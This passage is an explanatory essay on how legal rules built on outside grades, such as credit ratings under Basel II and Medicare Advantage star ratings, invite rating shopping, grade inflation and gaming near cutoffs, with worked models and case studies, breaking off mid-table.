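# Regulation by external grades: rating shopping, grade inflation and cliff effects, from bank capital to AI deployment

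## How a private grade becomes a legal requirement

Under regulation by external grades, a grade from an outside body determines what the law requires of a firm. In the standard case, a private credit rating agency gives a bond a letter grade, which determines how much of a bank's funding for that bond must come from the bank's owners. Similar rules have applied to brokers, insurers and money market funds, and the oldest rules of this kind date from the 1930s. The same questions arise when a test score or an outside safety review determines whether a developer may release an AI system.

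A grade with legal force is worth money to the firm that receives it, whether or not it is accurate. Three problems tend to follow. Firms may collect several grades and use only the most favorable (rating shopping). Grades may gradually become higher than the quality they are supposed to measure justifies (grade inflation). A very small change in a grade may cause a large change in legal requirements (a cliff effect). Credit ratings have the longest record on all three problems.

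### The parts of the rule

Suppose a manufacturer borrows $100 million by selling bonds to a bank, and a rating agency has graded the bonds A-. Under the international bank rules of 2004, the bank needs at least $4 million of capital against them. If the agency had graded them BBB+, one step lower, the bank would need $8 million.

Every rule of this kind has the same parts. The applicant is whoever gains from a good grade. Here that is both the manufacturer, which can borrow more cheaply, and the bank, which needs less capital. The grader, here the rating agency, places the bond on a scale of grades. The regulator sets a cutoff on that scale, here between A- and BBB+, and the legal consequence of falling below it, here $4 million of extra capital. But the agency decides which side of the cutoff the bond falls on.

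### What a credit rating measures

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. *Whither the credit ratings industry?*, a Bank of England paper by Deb, Manning and colleagues (2011), describes ratings as ordinal, meaning that an AA bond should be safer than an A bond but the letters do not show by how much. Standard & Poor's (S&P) bases its ranking on the probability of default, while Moody's uses expected loss, which also depends on how much lenders recover after a default.

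The S&P scale runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades into three, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative". Moody's uses different symbols (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on) for much the same scale.

On average, companies with lower bond ratings have defaulted more often. In the S&P figures for 1981 to 2009 that Deb and colleagues reproduce, 0.1% of A-rated borrowers defaulted within a year, against 0.3% at BBB, 1.0% at BB, 4.9% at B and 28% in the lowest group. But the rates varied widely from year to year. At B they ranged from 0.2% to 13.8%, and in the lowest group the rate came close to 50% in 2009. Agencies try to keep ratings steady through good times and bad, so the same letter can go with different default rates in different years. A regulator who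 attaches a fixed capital charge to a letter is therefore treating a ranking of borrowers as a measurement of their default risk.

### What bank capital is for

A bank funds its lending partly with deposits and other borrowing and partly with its owners' money, which is roughly its capital. If loans go bad, the owners lose first, and depositors are safe until the capital has run out. Weber and Darbellay (2008), in *The Regulatory Use of Credit Ratings in Bank Capital Requirement Regulations*, give the usual justification for a legal minimum for capital: a bank's failure hurts its depositors and can spread to other banks and the wider economy.

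The first international standard, agreed in 1988 and now known as Basel I, set the minimum capital requirement at 8%. It treated loans to strong and weak companies the same. As Weber and Darbellay explain, this pushed banks towards riskier business, since a risky loan needed no more capital than a safe one and usually paid more interest. Regulators who wanted to require more capital for riskier loans needed a way to identify them. By then American regulators had been using ratings for that purpose for more than half a century.

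### The bank rules of the 1930s

Ratings began as a product for investors. John Moody published his first ratings, of railway bonds, in 1909, and for decades the agencies made their money from subscriptions.

Regulators first used the agencies' ratings as an emergency measure. In the summer of 1931 bond prices were collapsing, and valuing banks' bonds at market prices threatened to make many banks insolvent on paper. On 29 August the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the national banks, told examiners to stop demanding write-downs on government, state and municipal bonds, and on any other bond in the agencies' top four grades. Bonds with lower grades stayed at market value. *Understanding Rating Addiction* (Flandreau and Sławatyniec, 2013) quotes the instruction from the US National Archives and points out that it did not explain what a rating was, so the examiners evidently already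 knew. On this account, the Comptroller adopted a habit that lawyers and bankers already had. In a 1922 Pennsylvania case over a bond held by a trustee, which had fallen from about 98 to the low 70s, the audit judge checked Moody's 1914 manual and found that the bond had been rated A.

A stricter rule followed in 1936. Levich, Majnoni and Reinhart (2002), in *Ratings, Rating Agencies and the Global Financial System*, summarise it as a ban on banks buying bonds below investment grade. The 1931 instruction had changed how a bank valued a low-rated bond, whereas under the new rule it could not buy one. (The Comptroller's office took ratings out of its definition of investment grade in 2012, as the OCC (2012) recorded.)

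The authorities trusted the rating agencies even though the agencies had failed to foresee the crash. Flandreau, Gaillard and Packer, in *Ratings Performance Regulation and the Great Depression*, examined the agencies' record on foreign government bonds and concluded that better forecasting cannot explain this trust. They attribute it instead to a belief that the agencies, unlike other financial firms, had no conflicts of interest. That belief was reasonable while investors paid for the ratings.

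### From investors paying to issuers paying

Between 1968 and 1970, the rating agencies moved in stages to charging the borrowers whose bonds they graded, according to the archival history *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021). The largest agencies still use this arrangement, known as issuer-pays.

There were several reasons for the switch. Subscribers could pass ratings on to people who had not paid, and an article in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) puts much of the blame on cheap photocopying. The article also mentions the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway, which frightened bond buyers and made borrowers more willing to pay for a certificate of quality. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), written for Congress after the Enron collapse, the market also wanted deeper analysis, which cost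 more to produce.

By 2002 executives of Moody's and Fitch were telling the SEC that about 90% of their revenue came from issuers. Fees generally rose with the size of the bond issue. The agencies accepted that this created a potential conflict of interest but thought they could manage it. S&P said no issuer supplied more than about 2% of its ratings revenue, and they all argued that a reputation for honest grades was worth more than any one client.

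### The SEC's rule of 1975

The SEC wrote ratings into its own rules just after this change. Its net capital rule required brokers to hold a cushion against losses on the securities they owned. To calculate the cushion, a broker had to deduct a percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each security. In 1975 the SEC allowed a smaller haircut on investment-grade bonds because, it later explained, they were typically easier to sell and steadier in price.

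The draft of late 1972 did not mention ratings, as *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* documents from the SEC's files. The idea came from the industry. The New York Stock Exchange already had its members use ratings to set haircuts, and firms close to the exchange asked the SEC to impose the same practice on every broker in the country. Only thirteen of the 151 letters in the first consultation mentioned the rating agencies, and nine of those recommended using their ratings.

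Some SEC staff objected and wanted to rely on market prices. They had good grounds, because the SEC had just investigated Penn Central, whose short-term debt kept its "prime" rating until three weeks before the bankruptcy. As late as September 1973, Lee Pickard, the official most involved in the drafting, said that staff were still undecided because the SEC had traditionally never commented on a security. Less than two months later, the published draft included the requirement. The final rule of June 1975 referred to ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs.

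The SEC's rule did not define "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) or name any agency. SEC staff, after consulting the commissioners, decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified, and informed firms by letter. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up the approach as "we know it when we see it". Staff admitted four more agencies over the next 25 years, but all four merged with or were bought by other recognised agencies, leaving only the original three at the start of 2003. The most important test was whether the main users of ratings already regarded an agency as credible. Critics told the SEC that this was circular, since a new agency could hardly win those users without the official status. Congress passed a law on recognition in 2006. By March 2024 there were ten NRSROs, according to the Congressional Research Service, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch took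 91% of the revenue.

Meanwhile other lawmakers had borrowed the SEC's list. In 1984 Congress defined a class of mortgage securities partly by requiring one of the top two grades from an NRSRO. The Department of Education used NRSRO ratings when judging whether colleges were financially sound enough to take part in student aid programmes. El Salvador let rating agencies register under its securities law on the basis of SEC recognition. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls the value that a rating gains from rules like these the "regulatory licence".

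These rules relied on the grade to different degrees. Money market funds could buy only short-term debt in the top two grades, or unrated debt of similar quality. A good grade was not enough, because the fund's adviser also had to decide independently that the credit risk was minimal. The haircut rule used the grade directly in the calculation.

### Basel II and securitised debt

The international version came with the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), known as Basel II. The Committee is a group of bank supervisors whose standards have legal effect once national authorities adopt them. Basel II kept the minimum capital requirement at 8% of "risk-weighted" assets, calculated by multiplying each holding by a percentage called its risk weight. Banks could estimate risk with their own models if their supervisor approved. The other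 method, the standardised approach, used ratings to set the weights.

Basel II had one set of weights for companies and another for securitised debt. In a securitisation, a bank or other arranger pools many loans, such as mortgages, and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims come in layers, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a $100 million pool backs a junior tranche of $5 million, a middle one of $10 million and a senior one of $85 million. If the loans lose $5 million, the junior investors lose everything and the other investors are unaffected. At $15 million, the middle investors have lost everything too, while the senior investors are still paid in full. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore produce a large amount of AAA debt. A thin tranche can also go from sound to worthless over a small range of losses, which is a reason to require more capital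 for a poorly rated tranche than for a company bond with the same rating.

These are the standardised weights from the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), with the capital that a bank needs against a holding of $100 million:

| Rating | Company debt: weight | Company debt: capital | Securitised debt: weight | Securitised debt: capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 20% | $1.6m | 20% | $1.6m |
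| A+ to A- | 50% | $4m | 50% | $4m |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 100% | $8m | 100% | $8m |
| BB+ to BB- | 100% | $8m | 350% | $28m |
| B+ and below | 150% | $12m | Deduction | $100m |
| Unrated | 100% | $8m | Deduction, with exceptions | $100m |

For the top row, the required capital is $100 million × 20% × 8% = $1.6 million. It rises to $8 million at a weight of 100% and $28 million at 350%. "Deduction" means the bank subtracts the whole holding from its capital, so every dollar of the investment needs a dollar of the owners' money. Only outside investors could use the 350% weight. A bank that had set up the securitisation had to deduct anything it kept that was rated below investment grade.

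The two columns diverge at the edge of investment grade. A one-notch downgrade from BBB- to BB+ leaves the requirement for a company bond unchanged, but raises the requirement for a tranche from $8 million to $28 million. A further downgrade of the tranche from BB- to B+ raises it to $100 million.

For company debt, the weights arguably rose too little as ratings worsened. Levich and colleagues report a test by Edward Altman and Anthony Saunders, who compared an earlier draft of the weights with losses on US company bonds from 1981 to 1999. The draft required 1.5 times as much capital for the worst-rated group as for the group above it, while actual losses suggested a ratio of at least 3.2. Altman and Saunders also thought it illogical to give unrated debt a lower weight than the worst-rated debt, but the final text still did so. A bank lending $100 million to a very weak company needed $12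 million of capital if the company had a rating and $8 million if it had none, unless the national supervisor required more.

The drafters foresaw some misuse. National supervisors had to approve each agency against six criteria, including independence, and match its grades to risk weights. Banks could not choose a different agency for each loan. If two of a bank's chosen agencies disagreed, the higher weight applied. With three or more ratings, the bank used the higher of the two lowest weights. Ratings of securitised debt had to be public. European countries began to apply the framework in January 2007, so the rules in force when the crisis began differed from country to country.

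### Why regulators use other people's grades

The most obvious reason for regulators to use private ratings is cost. The agencies were already grading thousands of bonds, and Weber and Darbellay observe that handing the job to existing firms is cheap and easy to implement. One specialist can also study a borrower for all investors and supervisors, which saves each of them from repeating the work, and borrowers may show that specialist information they would never publish.

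Ratings also put very different borrowers on one scale, which matters when a single rule has to cover banks in many countries. The Joint Forum's *Stocktaking on the use of credit ratings* (2009), a survey of financial regulators from twelve countries, found ratings in the capital rules of every jurisdiction that replied. The Joint Forum explained that under Basel II, outside ratings made capital requirements more sensitive to risk and provided estimates that banks could not easily produce themselves, for instance because securitised products had too little statistical history. This last argument is weakened by the fact that the agencies lacked the same history. Deb and colleagues note that the data on the underlying loans typically did not go back far enough to judge how a pool would perform.

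The remaining reason is political cover. In 1973 a New York congressman demanded regulation of the rating agencies because, in his view, they had unfairly raised his city's borrowing costs. If the SEC had issued the grades itself, that complaint would have been about the SEC. In 1976, after New York City's financial crisis, some members of Congress wanted cities to be able to appeal downgrades to the SEC. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* reports that Philip Loomis, an SEC commissioner, did not want the agency drawn into judging which cities were likely to default. Other witnesses attacked the idea of a federal rating agency as an assault on state and local sovereignty, and the appeals proposal soon died.

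## What a cutoff does to behaviour on both sides of it

Once a grade has legal force, firms plan around the cutoff. How far they go depends on how much the better side is worth and how much it costs to get there.

### A simple model

Suppose a regulator grants a benefit worth B to every applicant who scores at least T, and nothing to the rest. Raising a score by x points costs kx²/2, where k measures how hard the score is to raise. Because x is squared, each extra point costs more than the last, as it would if applicants made the easiest fixes first.

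An applicant who is d points short can sensibly either stay put or climb exactly d points. Climbing part of the way costs money and earns nothing, and climbing past T costs more and earns nothing extra. The climb is worth it if B is at least kd²/2, which means d is at most √(2B/k). Everyone within that distance below the cutoff therefore moves exactly to T, and everyone further below stays put.

If the cutoff is 70, the benefit is $5 million and k is $100,000, then √(2 × 5,000,000 / 100,000) = √100 = 10, so applicants who would otherwise score between 60 and 70 raise their scores to 70.

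| Starting score | Points short | Cost of reaching 70 | Gain after cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | $20m | -$15m | 50 |
| 59 | 11 | $6.05m | -$1.05m | 59 |
| 61 | 9 | $4.05m | $0.95m | 70 |
| 65 | 5 | $1.25m | $3.75m | 70 |
| 69 | 1 | $0.05m | $4.95m | 70 |
| 80 | 0 | none | $5m | 80 |

An applicant at exactly 60 breaks even. A benefit four times as large would double the reach, to 20 points.

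The calculation is the same whether an applicant spends the money on making a better product or only on raising the score, for instance by rehearsing the test or finding a more lenient grader. Suppose k is $100,000 for real improvement but only $25,000 for gaming. Someone five points short would pay $1.25 million to improve and $312,500 to game, and gaming is also worthwhile from as far as 20 points below the cutoff. An applicant who can combine the two will do both, with four points of gaming for every point of improvement at these prices.

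Suppose gaming carries an expected penalty of $1 million, say a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, and each applicant must choose one method. An applicant five points short will improve, because gaming now costs slightly more than improvement ($1.31 million against $1.25 million). An applicant nine points short will game, because gaming costs $2.01 million and improvement $4.05 million. A flat penalty therefore deters applicants who were already nearly good enough, but those between about 5 and 18 points short still cheat.

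Real scores also depend partly on luck. An applicant who cannot be sure of the result will aim a little above the cutoff, and one who is already just above it may spend money to widen the margin. Scores therefore cluster less tightly at the cutoff.

### How researchers measure bunching

Suppose five applicants start at every whole score from 50 to 90, all with the same benefit and only the $100,000 method available. After the rule takes effect, nobody scores between 60 and 69, assuming that those who would only break even also move, and 55 applicants score 70. The 50 extra applicants at 70 are the 50 missing from the scores just below it.

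Researchers usually cannot observe how scores would have been distributed without the rule, so they estimate it. They sort the scores into narrow bins, leave out the bins around the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the number of cases in each remaining bin and extend the curve across the gap. Bunching is the number of cases on the favourable side in excess of the curve, and the shortfall on the other side is a check on that estimate. Researchers can repeat the estimate on random resamples of the data to see roughly how much of the bunching could be chance.

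A researcher who knows the benefit B can also use the width of the hole to estimate k, without seeing any applicant's accounts. If the hole stretches 10 points below the cutoff, 2B/k must be about 100, so if B is $5 million, k is about $100,000.

All this assumes that the scores would have formed a smooth curve without the rule, which may not be true. People like round numbers, so scores may have piled up at 70 even before the rule existed. Comparing them with scores from years or places where 70 had no legal consequence would test this. A hole with no pile beside it may mean that failed applicants withdrew or did not disclose their results. Most importantly, real improvement and gaming can produce the same pattern of scores. Telling them apart requires an independent measurement of the same thing, such as the one researchers made of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

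### Effort near the line, indifference elsewhere

In the example, the rule gives only applicants who start between 60 and 70 a reason to improve. The applicant at 50 ignores it, although improvement there might benefit the public most. The applicant at 80 gains nothing by reaching 85 and, if quality costs money to maintain, can save by dropping to 70. Some of the firms clustered at the cutoff may therefore have come down to it. A regulator who watched only the pass rate would miss this decline, because those firms still pass.

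Investors face a similar choice among assets that someone else has already graded. Suppose two bonds have the same rating and therefore require the same capital, but one pays 4.0% a year and the other 4.6%. On a $100 million holding, the second bond earns an extra $600,000 a year with no extra capital. It usually pays more because other investors think it is riskier. Buying the riskiest, best-paying asset that still qualifies for a grade is a form of what economists call reaching for yield.

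Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, looked for this among US insurers, the largest institutional holders of corporate bonds. The capital rules of the time sorted insurers' bonds into six categories (now 20), with everything from AAA to A- in the safest one. Insurers preferred higher-rated bonds, as regulators intended. But among bonds with the same rating, they favoured those with higher yields and more expensive credit default swaps. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price reflects how likely other investors think default is. Swap prices matter here because a bond can also have a higher yield simply because it is hard to sell.

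The pattern held for newly issued bonds and for trading in existing ones, and it survived controls for a bond's liquidity, maturity and issuer. It was strongest in economic expansions and at insurers for which the capital requirement was more binding, as one would expect if the rules were a cause. It was also stronger at insurers with poor corporate governance, which suggests that the rules were not the only cause, since managers may also reach for yield at the owners' expense. Becker and Ivashina found that the bonds insurers acquired did not outperform, even though they were more volatile and more exposed to market-wide swings.

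Insurers then held more than $2.3 trillion of corporate and foreign debt, according to CFA Institute's research summary *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2016). Those that reached furthest for yield lost more of their equity in downturns. Companies also met the demand by issuing more risky bonds, so the distortion spread to firms that the capital rules did not cover.

Insurers later did something similar with collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are securitisations of company loans. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) found that insurers' CLO holdings grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. Insurers preferred the middle tranches, rated Aa, A or Baa, to the AAA ones. The paper attributes this, as Becker and Ivashina did for bonds, to capital rules that treat risk too coarsely. Narrower categories would leave insurers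 less room to choose riskier assets within each grade, but would also create more cutoffs.

### Forced sales after a downgrade

An investor who buys the riskiest bond in a grade is also more exposed to a downgrade. The most important cutoff is the lower edge of investment grade, below which insurance rules either bar insurers from holding a bond or require them to hold much more capital against it.

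Suppose a downgrade raises the capital an insurer needs against a $100 million bond holding by $3 million, and that this capital costs the insurer a net 10% a year. Keeping the bond then costs an extra $300,000 a year, or about $1.5 million over five years, so the insurer is better off selling at a discount of up to about 1.5% of the bond's value. An insurer with no spare capital, and no way to raise any, would accept a lower price. If most of the holders are insurers, they will all want to sell at the same time and will need other investors to buy.

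In *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad tested whether this happens, using records of American insurers' transactions from 2001 to 2005. Insurers held more than a third of investment-grade corporate bonds, which made them hard to replace as owners. Among insurers holding downgraded bonds, those more constrained by regulation were more likely to sell. Ellul and colleagues then compared the prices of bonds according to how likely regulation was to force their holders to sell.

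Bonds with a high probability of forced selling fell in price and then recovered. The recovery is the important evidence, because a fall caused by a shortage of buyers should fade as new buyers arrive. A downgrade may also be bad news about the borrower, which would lower the price of any bond, but that kind of fall has no particular reason to reverse. The price effects also appeared larger when the insurance industry was in distress and other potential buyers were short of capital.

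The timing of ratings makes this worse. Agencies aim for steady grades, so they tend to downgrade late, when the market price already reflects the borrower's troubles. Such a downgrade adds little information but still changes the capital requirement. It is also likely to come in a recession, alongside many others, when insurers have lost capital on other investments and the usual bargain hunters have little money. But steady ratings can prevent some forced sales, because a bond that weakens for only a few months may never cross the cutoff. The likely result is fewer forced sales in ordinary years and more of them bunched together in bad ones.

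Insurers do not sell in every crisis. *Gambling for Recovery*, a study of the market crash of March 2020, found no clear evidence of fire sales by insurers. As prices dropped, they began to buy high-yield assets, which helped steady the market but strained their own solvency. This is consistent with the finding of Ellul and colleagues, which concerns particular downgraded bonds and the insurers with least room to keep them, but it suggests that a general fall in prices may not set off the same selling.

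### The four-star bonus in Medicare Advantage

Cutoffs have similar effects outside finance. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the health cover that the US government guarantees to people aged 65 and over and to some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, rates the insurers' contracts from one to five stars and pays more for those with at least four. Because CMS does the grading itself, insurers cannot shop for a more lenient grader, which makes the programme useful for studying the effects of a cutoff separately from those of rating shopping.

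CMS scores each contract on about 40 measures, such as cancer screening rates and customer service. It gives each result one to five stars, takes a weighted average and rounds that to the nearest half star. An average of 3.749999 becomes three and a half stars and 3.750000 becomes four, so the effective cutoff for the bonus is 3.75.

KFF's *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion on the Medicare Advantage Quality* (2026) explains how star ratings affect what insurers are paid. CMS sets a "benchmark", the most it will pay per member in a given county, and the insurer bids what it expects the basic cover to cost. If the bid is lower, the insurer receives the bid plus a share of the difference. Four stars normally add five percentage points to the benchmark. If the benchmark is $1,000 a month and the bid is $900, an insurer with three and a half stars gets 65% of the $100 difference, or $65.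 With four stars, the benchmark is $1,050 and the insurer gets 65% of $150, or $97.50. The extra $32.50 a month is $390 per member per year, close to the actual average of $381 for individual plans in 2026. For a contract with 500,000 members, that is $195 million a year.

KFF puts the programme's total cost at $13.4 billion or more in 2026, up from $3.0 billion in 2015. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026) reports that 37% of contracts have four stars or more in the 2027 ratings, and that those contracts cover 71% of members. The model predicts this pattern, because the bonus grows with membership while the cost of improvements such as a better call centre probably grows more slowly. But the figures are weak evidence for the model, since members may choose plans with more stars, and large insurers may be better run. A proper test for bunching would need the unrounded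 averages.

According to Elevance Health's *Complaint* (2024) in its lawsuit against CMS, one of the insurer's contracts had an unrounded average of 3.749565, which was 0.000435 short of the cutoff, and the miss cost it at least $375 million. Elevance argued that the calculation was nowhere near accurate to that many decimals and wanted the average rounded to two. To set the thresholds for many of the measures, CMS sorts contracts into random groups, using the same random seed every year, and Elevance said that reshuffling the contracts gives different thresholds. Judge Mark Pittman ruled for CMS in August 2025, saying that some contracts will always "fall a hair's breadth short" (Becker's, *Elevance loses Medicare Advantage star ratings challenge*).

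CMS makes test calls to insurers' call centres, and one failed call rules out five stars on that measure. UnitedHealthcare argued that an eight-minute call failed because of the CMS caller's mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare wins 2025 star ratings lawsuit requiring CMS to recalculate results* reports that the court ordered new ratings. Humana brought a similar case over three calls and lost.

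In May 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ruled, in a case brought by Clover Health, that CMS had wrongly counted 20 measures. CMS had no authority to use the data behind ten of them and had not consulted properly on the others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS appeals court decision behind 2026 MA star ratings recalculations*. In June CMS recalculated every insurer's 2026 ratings but changed only those that went up, which KFF expects to add about $600 million to bonus spending in 2027. CMS has appealed the ruling. Elevance sued again because CMS had used a different method for Clover than for its competitors, which Elevance says cost it $115 million (Pifer Parduhn, *Elevance sues CMS after Medicare Advantage stars recalculation*, 2026).

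The next ratings, for 2027, were published in October 2026 and moved share prices within hours. Humana's largest contract, with more than two million members, rose from three and a half stars to four, and the company's shares gained as much as 13%. Alignment Healthcare's largest contract, which covers about 81% of its members, was downgraded, and its shares fell 23%, as Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses* reported. UnitedHealth sued in November over the ratings of 45 contracts, and CVS said it stood to lose more than $2 billion, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *UnitedHealth intente un procès contre le gouvernement américain suite à la baisse*. UnitedHealth's suit was at least the fifteenth over the 2027 ratings, according to UA.News' *UnitedHealth challenges lowered Medicare Advantage ratings*.

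In terms of the model, a lawsuit is another way to raise a score, and it is most attractive to insurers just below the line, where changing one measure or one call would be enough to cross it. Insurers just above the line have no reason to complain about errors in their favour. Corrections therefore tend to push ratings up, even if CMS errs equally in both directions.

It is doubtful that the bonus improves care. KFF notes that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, and other critics think the ratings include too many measures. One rating also covers every plan under a contract, even though those plans can differ in benefits, costs and networks.

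### The case for sharp cutoffs

Sharp cutoffs are easy to administer. The regulator only has to decide whether each applicant meets the cutoff, and a court or a journalist can check that decision. Some legal consequences are also binary, such as whether a bank may buy a bond. And if the cutoff marks the lowest acceptable standard, the rule works as intended when it leads applicants just below the cutoff to improve enough to meet it.

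A fixed cutoff also lets firms plan. A bond issuer can learn in advance which rating would change a buyer's capital requirement. Planning is harder for Medicare Advantage insurers, because CMS uses their latest results to reset the thresholds for individual measures every year. KFF attributes the drop in the share of members in bonus plans, from 75% in 2025 to 68% in 2026, to changes in those thresholds.

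The strongest argument for a sharp cutoff may be that it is hard to bargain over. An official with discretion to forgive a near miss will hear from every applicant that narrowly missed, and rounding more generously only moves the line so that somebody else falls just short. A gradual scale can also encourage disputes. If Elevance's $375 million had risen evenly between averages of 3.5 and 4, its miss would have cost about $326,000, but every hundredth of a point in that range would have been worth $7.5 million to the contract. An insurer at 3.6, which today gains nothing from disputing one phone call, would therefore have had a reason to sue.

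A sharp cutoff protects the regulator from haggling only to the extent that the score itself is hard to dispute. In the Medicare lawsuits, insurers have mostly challenged the measures, the test calls and the rounding rather than the four-star requirement.

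## How applicants shop for the best grade

An insurer that narrowly misses four stars can only dispute the result, but a bond issuer that narrowly misses a rating can go to another agency. This can help the issuer even if the second agency isn't lenient, as long as it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Why the best of several honest grades is too high

Suppose an applicant needs a score of 70 to pass and has a true quality of 66. Each grader's score is the true quality plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (σ) of 4 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 4 points of the true quality. A single grader has about a 16% chance of passing this applicant. If the applicant collects five independent scores, the chance that all five fall short is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 58%.

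The best score also overstates quality on average. The larger of two scores is their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased and the gap is 1.13σ on average, so the larger score exceeds the truth by 0.56σ. The excess grows with the number of graders, though more and more slowly:

| Independent graders | Average excess of the best score | In points, if σ is 4 | Chance of passing from one σ below the cutoff |
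|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 2.3 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 3.4 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 4.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 6.2 | 82% |

Every grader in this example is right on average, so the bias comes entirely from the applicant's choice of which score to use. The same arithmetic applies when a developer tries several versions of an AI model and submits only the best one to a leaderboard.

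Real graders often read the same accounts and make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, each grader's error has a part common to all graders and an independent part with standard deviation σ√(1-ρ). Applicants can gain only from the independent part when they shop, so every excess in the table is multiplied by √(1-ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 this factor is one half, and the best of five scores exceeds the truth by 0.58σ on average.

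If passing is worth $5 million, one more independent grade is worth about $790,000 to an applicant one σ below the cutoff who has not yet passed, because it gives a 16% chance of passing. For an applicant two σ below, the chance is 2.3% and the extra grade is worth about $114,000. Shopping, like gaming, therefore appeals most to applicants who are already close to the cutoff.

### Complex products and honest disagreement

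Issuers had been choosing and paying their rating agencies for more than thirty years before the 2008 crisis, and for most of that time upgrades outnumbered downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed, using a 2009 model, that shopping became a serious problem so late because assets had become more complex. Honest agencies give a simple bond nearly the same grade, so a second opinion is hardly worth its fee. Their grades vary more when a product is hard to analyse, and the best grade is then further from the truth.

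Complexity raises the σ in the table, which is the standard deviation of the agencies' errors. If σ is 0.2 notches, the best of three grades is too high by 0.17 notches on average, which will rarely change the letter. If σ is 1.5 notches, it is too high by 1.27 notches. Adding agencies increases the bias, even if every agency stays honest.

There is good evidence that rating agencies disagree more about opaque borrowers. *Credit ratings and the standardised approach to credit risk in Basel II* (Van Roy, 2005) reviews Donald Morgan's study of almost 8,000 US bonds issued between 1983 and 1993. Moody's and S&P gave different ratings to 63% of the banks' bonds and 81% of the insurers' bonds, and they disagreed less about other industries. When they disagreed, Moody's was usually stricter. An issuer that knows which agency is more lenient about its kind of debt can go straight to that agency.

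Agencies disagreed a great deal about collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securitisations of bonds, loans or tranches of other securitisations. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compared the assumptions that Moody's and S&P used for the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. When both sets of assumptions were put into the same model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%.

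### Preliminary ratings and hidden ones

Shopping for CDO ratings was cheap. The investment bank arranging a deal sent each agency a proposed structure and legal documents, and its staff often stayed in close touch with the analysts. The agencies did not share their results, but Griffin and colleagues explain that a banker could selectively tell one agency about another's preliminary view. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one questionable deal. The banker then went to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

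Investors can correct for hidden grades if they know how many there were. Someone who knows that a published 72 is the best of five scores can subtract 1.16σ, or 4.7 points, to get an unbiased estimate of about 67. For this reason, Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt argued that shopping would do no harm if issuers had to disclose every rating they had requested. Without disclosure, sceptical investors will discount any lone grade, even if the applicant asked only once. That applicant then has a reason to buy another grade just to show that it can get one.

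CDO investors did apply such a discount. In the deals for which Griffin and colleagues had prices, AAA tranches rated by only one of the two large agencies paid 0.04 percentage points more a year than tranches rated by both. On a typical $547 million of AAA debt lasting seven years, the extra yield adds up to about $1.5 million, three times the usual fee for a rating. Investors demanded it when the Moody's rating was missing, but not when the S&P rating was.

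A capital rule does not correct for rating shopping. If a bank needs $4 million of capital against an A-rated bond, it needs that amount whether the A was the issuer's only rating or the best of five. The bank may therefore want the bond even if it knows the rating is too high.

### Staying unrated

A weak borrower can also go without a rating. As described earlier, Basel II required less capital for a loan to an unrated company than for a loan to one in the worst-rated group. The gap was relatively larger for some loans to banks. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II with the capital rules, gave national supervisors two options for weighting those loans. Under the option based on each bank's own rating, a long-term loan had a weight of 100% if the bank was rated between BB+ and B-, and 50% if it was unrated. A $100 million loan therefore needed $8 million of capital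 if the bank was rated in that range and $4 million if it was unrated, or more if the unrated bank's government had a weight above 50%.

A borrower can ask for a preliminary rating, accept it if it is good, and otherwise stay unrated and fall back on the risk weight for unrated companies. The Basel Committee tried to limit this advantage by telling supervisors to raise that weight if default rates in their country justified it. Supervisors could also let a bank ignore company ratings and apply a 100% weight to every company, but the bank could not do this only for companies with bad ratings. The capital rules for securitised debt were much harsher, so staying unrated was rarely an option and the arranger needed a good rating from at least one agency.

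An agency could fill the gap by publishing a rating that nobody ordered. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* (2019) lets supervisors accept these unsolicited ratings if their quality is as good as that of ordered ones, but warns that agencies might use them to pressure borrowers into paying for a rating.

### Rules for choosing among several grades

Regulators can also limit shopping by specifying which grade counts. Basel II used the worse of two ratings and, in effect, the second best of three or more, and the Basel Committee has kept that approach. With honest graders and independent errors, the possible rules compare as follows:

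| Grade that counts | Average error | Chance of passing from one σ below the cutoff | Chance of passing from one σ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Better of two | +0.56σ | 29% | 97% |
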